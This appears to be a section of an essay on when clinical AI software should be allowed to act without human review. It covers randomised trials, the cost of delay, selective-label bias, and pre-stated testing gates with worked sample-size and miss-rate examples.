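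### Randomised trials and the cost of waiting

Others want AI to meet the standard for new drugs. *Transforming sepsis management* (2025) notes that regulators expect randomised trials for drugs, while fewer than 10% of the AI devices authorised by the FDA have support from prospective trials. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* (2026) sets out six stages for software that helps doctors choose heart drugs, with a randomised trial after silent testing and early clinical use. Both papers concern software that assists doctors. The case for a trial is stronger when software acts alone, because no doctor can catch its errors before they affect patients.

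The main objection is that trials need many patients, and far more when the harm is rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in complications from 10% to 12%, a trial needs about 3,800 patients in each group. For a rise from 1% to 1.2%, it needs about 43,000. A language model may be obsolete before a trial that large has enrolled enough patients.

Most trials compare AI assistance with no AI, which does not show whether a system should have more authority. A more useful trial would randomly assign cases to the same system either with or without prior review. The expense of such a trial is easiest to justify where an error could cause serious and permanent harm.

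Kalra and Groves (2017) argue against waiting too long, using self-driving cars as their example. They compared allowing wide use of cars once they were 10% safer than the average American driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. In their model, early use saved more lives in the long term under every combination of conditions they tried, and in the short term under nearly every one, according to their report as quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* explains that the difference could be hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years.

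This is a good argument against demanding near-perfection, but it depends on knowing that the cars are 10% safer. Kalra and Paddock's earlier calculation implies that confirming even a 20% reduction in deaths would take billions of miles of driving. If the cars were 10% more dangerous, releasing them early would cause more deaths. Even if total deaths fell, it might be unfair to put some people, such as road workers, at greater risk.

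The harm from waiting also depends on what people have in the meantime. In MASAI, AI-supported screening found more cancers while a radiologist still read every mammogram, so keeping that radiologist for longer mostly takes up working time. Waiting harms patients more where the alternative is no care.

### Evidence gathered under human review

Evidence collected while a person reviews a system's decisions may not show how reliable the system would be without review. One reason is that the correct answers are known only for the cases the reviewer chooses to check. Suppose that software clears 1,000 patients of a disease, and a reviewing doctor orders scans for the 100 who worry her most. The scans show that five of them have the disease. The share of cleared patients who have the disease is 0.5% if none of the other 900 have it, but about 5% if the doctor's choice of patients was no better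 than chance.

Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) presents a method that corrects for both selective labels and a changed mix of patients. On intensive care records, its error estimates were more accurate than those of methods that correct for only one. But it assumes that past decisions depended on recorded information. If a doctor ordered a scan because a patient looked pale, and nobody wrote that down, the correction can fail.

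Reviewers also affect the system's inputs and what happens next. Part of the Epic sepsis model's accuracy came from orders that doctors had already placed. When a person corrects an agent's third step, the agent continues from a sound position that it might not have reached alone.

An organisation can narrow this gap before removing review. Reviewers can record their own decisions before seeing the system's, and researchers can establish the correct answer for a random sample of cleared cases. The organisation can then remove prior review for a small, randomly chosen share of low-risk cases and compare their outcomes with those of the rest. Utah's plan instead ends prior review for a whole group of drugs at once, which leaves no similar patients for comparison.

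### What a gate should state in advance

A gate, in this sense, is a decision point between two levels of authority. It is useful only if the organisation writes down its conditions before seeing the results. In an invented example, a hospital is considering whether to let software issue normal chest X-ray reports alone:

| | Too vague | Testable |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Chest X-rays | Adult outpatients, two named scanners, one software version |
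| Comparator | Radiologists | The software with a radiologist's review, on the same X-rays |
| Pass mark | High accuracy | Critical misses below 0.2% of cleared X-rays, with 95% confidence |
| Subgroups | No bias | A stated limit for each sex and age group |
| Going back | Regular review | Two critical misses among 500 cleared X-rays rechecked in a month |

A hospital considering whether to let software read X-rays alone should compare it with the arrangement it would replace. Suppose the software alone misses 2% of abnormal X-rays, a radiologist alone misses 3%, and the two together miss 0.6%. Removing the radiologist would more than triple the misses, even though the software outperforms the radiologist. The hospital may accept some increase in return for the time saved, as long as it states the limit beforehand.

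Van Calster and colleagues criticise pass marks such as an AUC above 0.7 or 0.8 because they have no scientific basis. A better mark starts from the consequences. If the software will clear 20,000 X-rays a year, a rate of 0.2% means 40 critical misses. The hospital then has to decide how many cleared X-rays radiologists will check and how many misses it will allow:

| Cleared X-rays checked | Misses allowed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.2% | Chance of passing if it is 0.05% |
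|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 0 | 5% | 47% |
| 2,370 | 1 | 5% | 67% |
| 3,150 | 2 | 5% | 79% |

All three tests are equally likely to pass a system at the 0.2% limit, but the smallest would, more than half of the time, reject a system that is four times as safe. The hospital has to choose one size in advance. If it starts with 1,500 X-rays and keeps adding more until the software passes, an unsafe system gets several chances to pass.

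The hospital also needs to measure the miss rate separately for each subgroup. If a tenth of the 3,150 X-rays come from people over 80, finding no misses in that group rules out only a miss rate above about 1%. The hospital can collect more X-rays from that group, or have a radiologist keep reading them while the software reports the others.

The trigger for going back involves the same trade-off as a drift alarm. If the true miss rate is 0.05%, the trigger in the example would occur by chance about once in three years. If the rate rises to 0.4%, it would probably occur within two months. The gate should also specify who must act, by when, and what evidence is needed to restore the software's authority. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire models.

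Going back to full review also requires enough radiologists. A hospital that has reassigned the ones who used to read those 20,000 X-rays cannot resume full review the next day, so the gate should include the number of radiologists the hospital will keep available.
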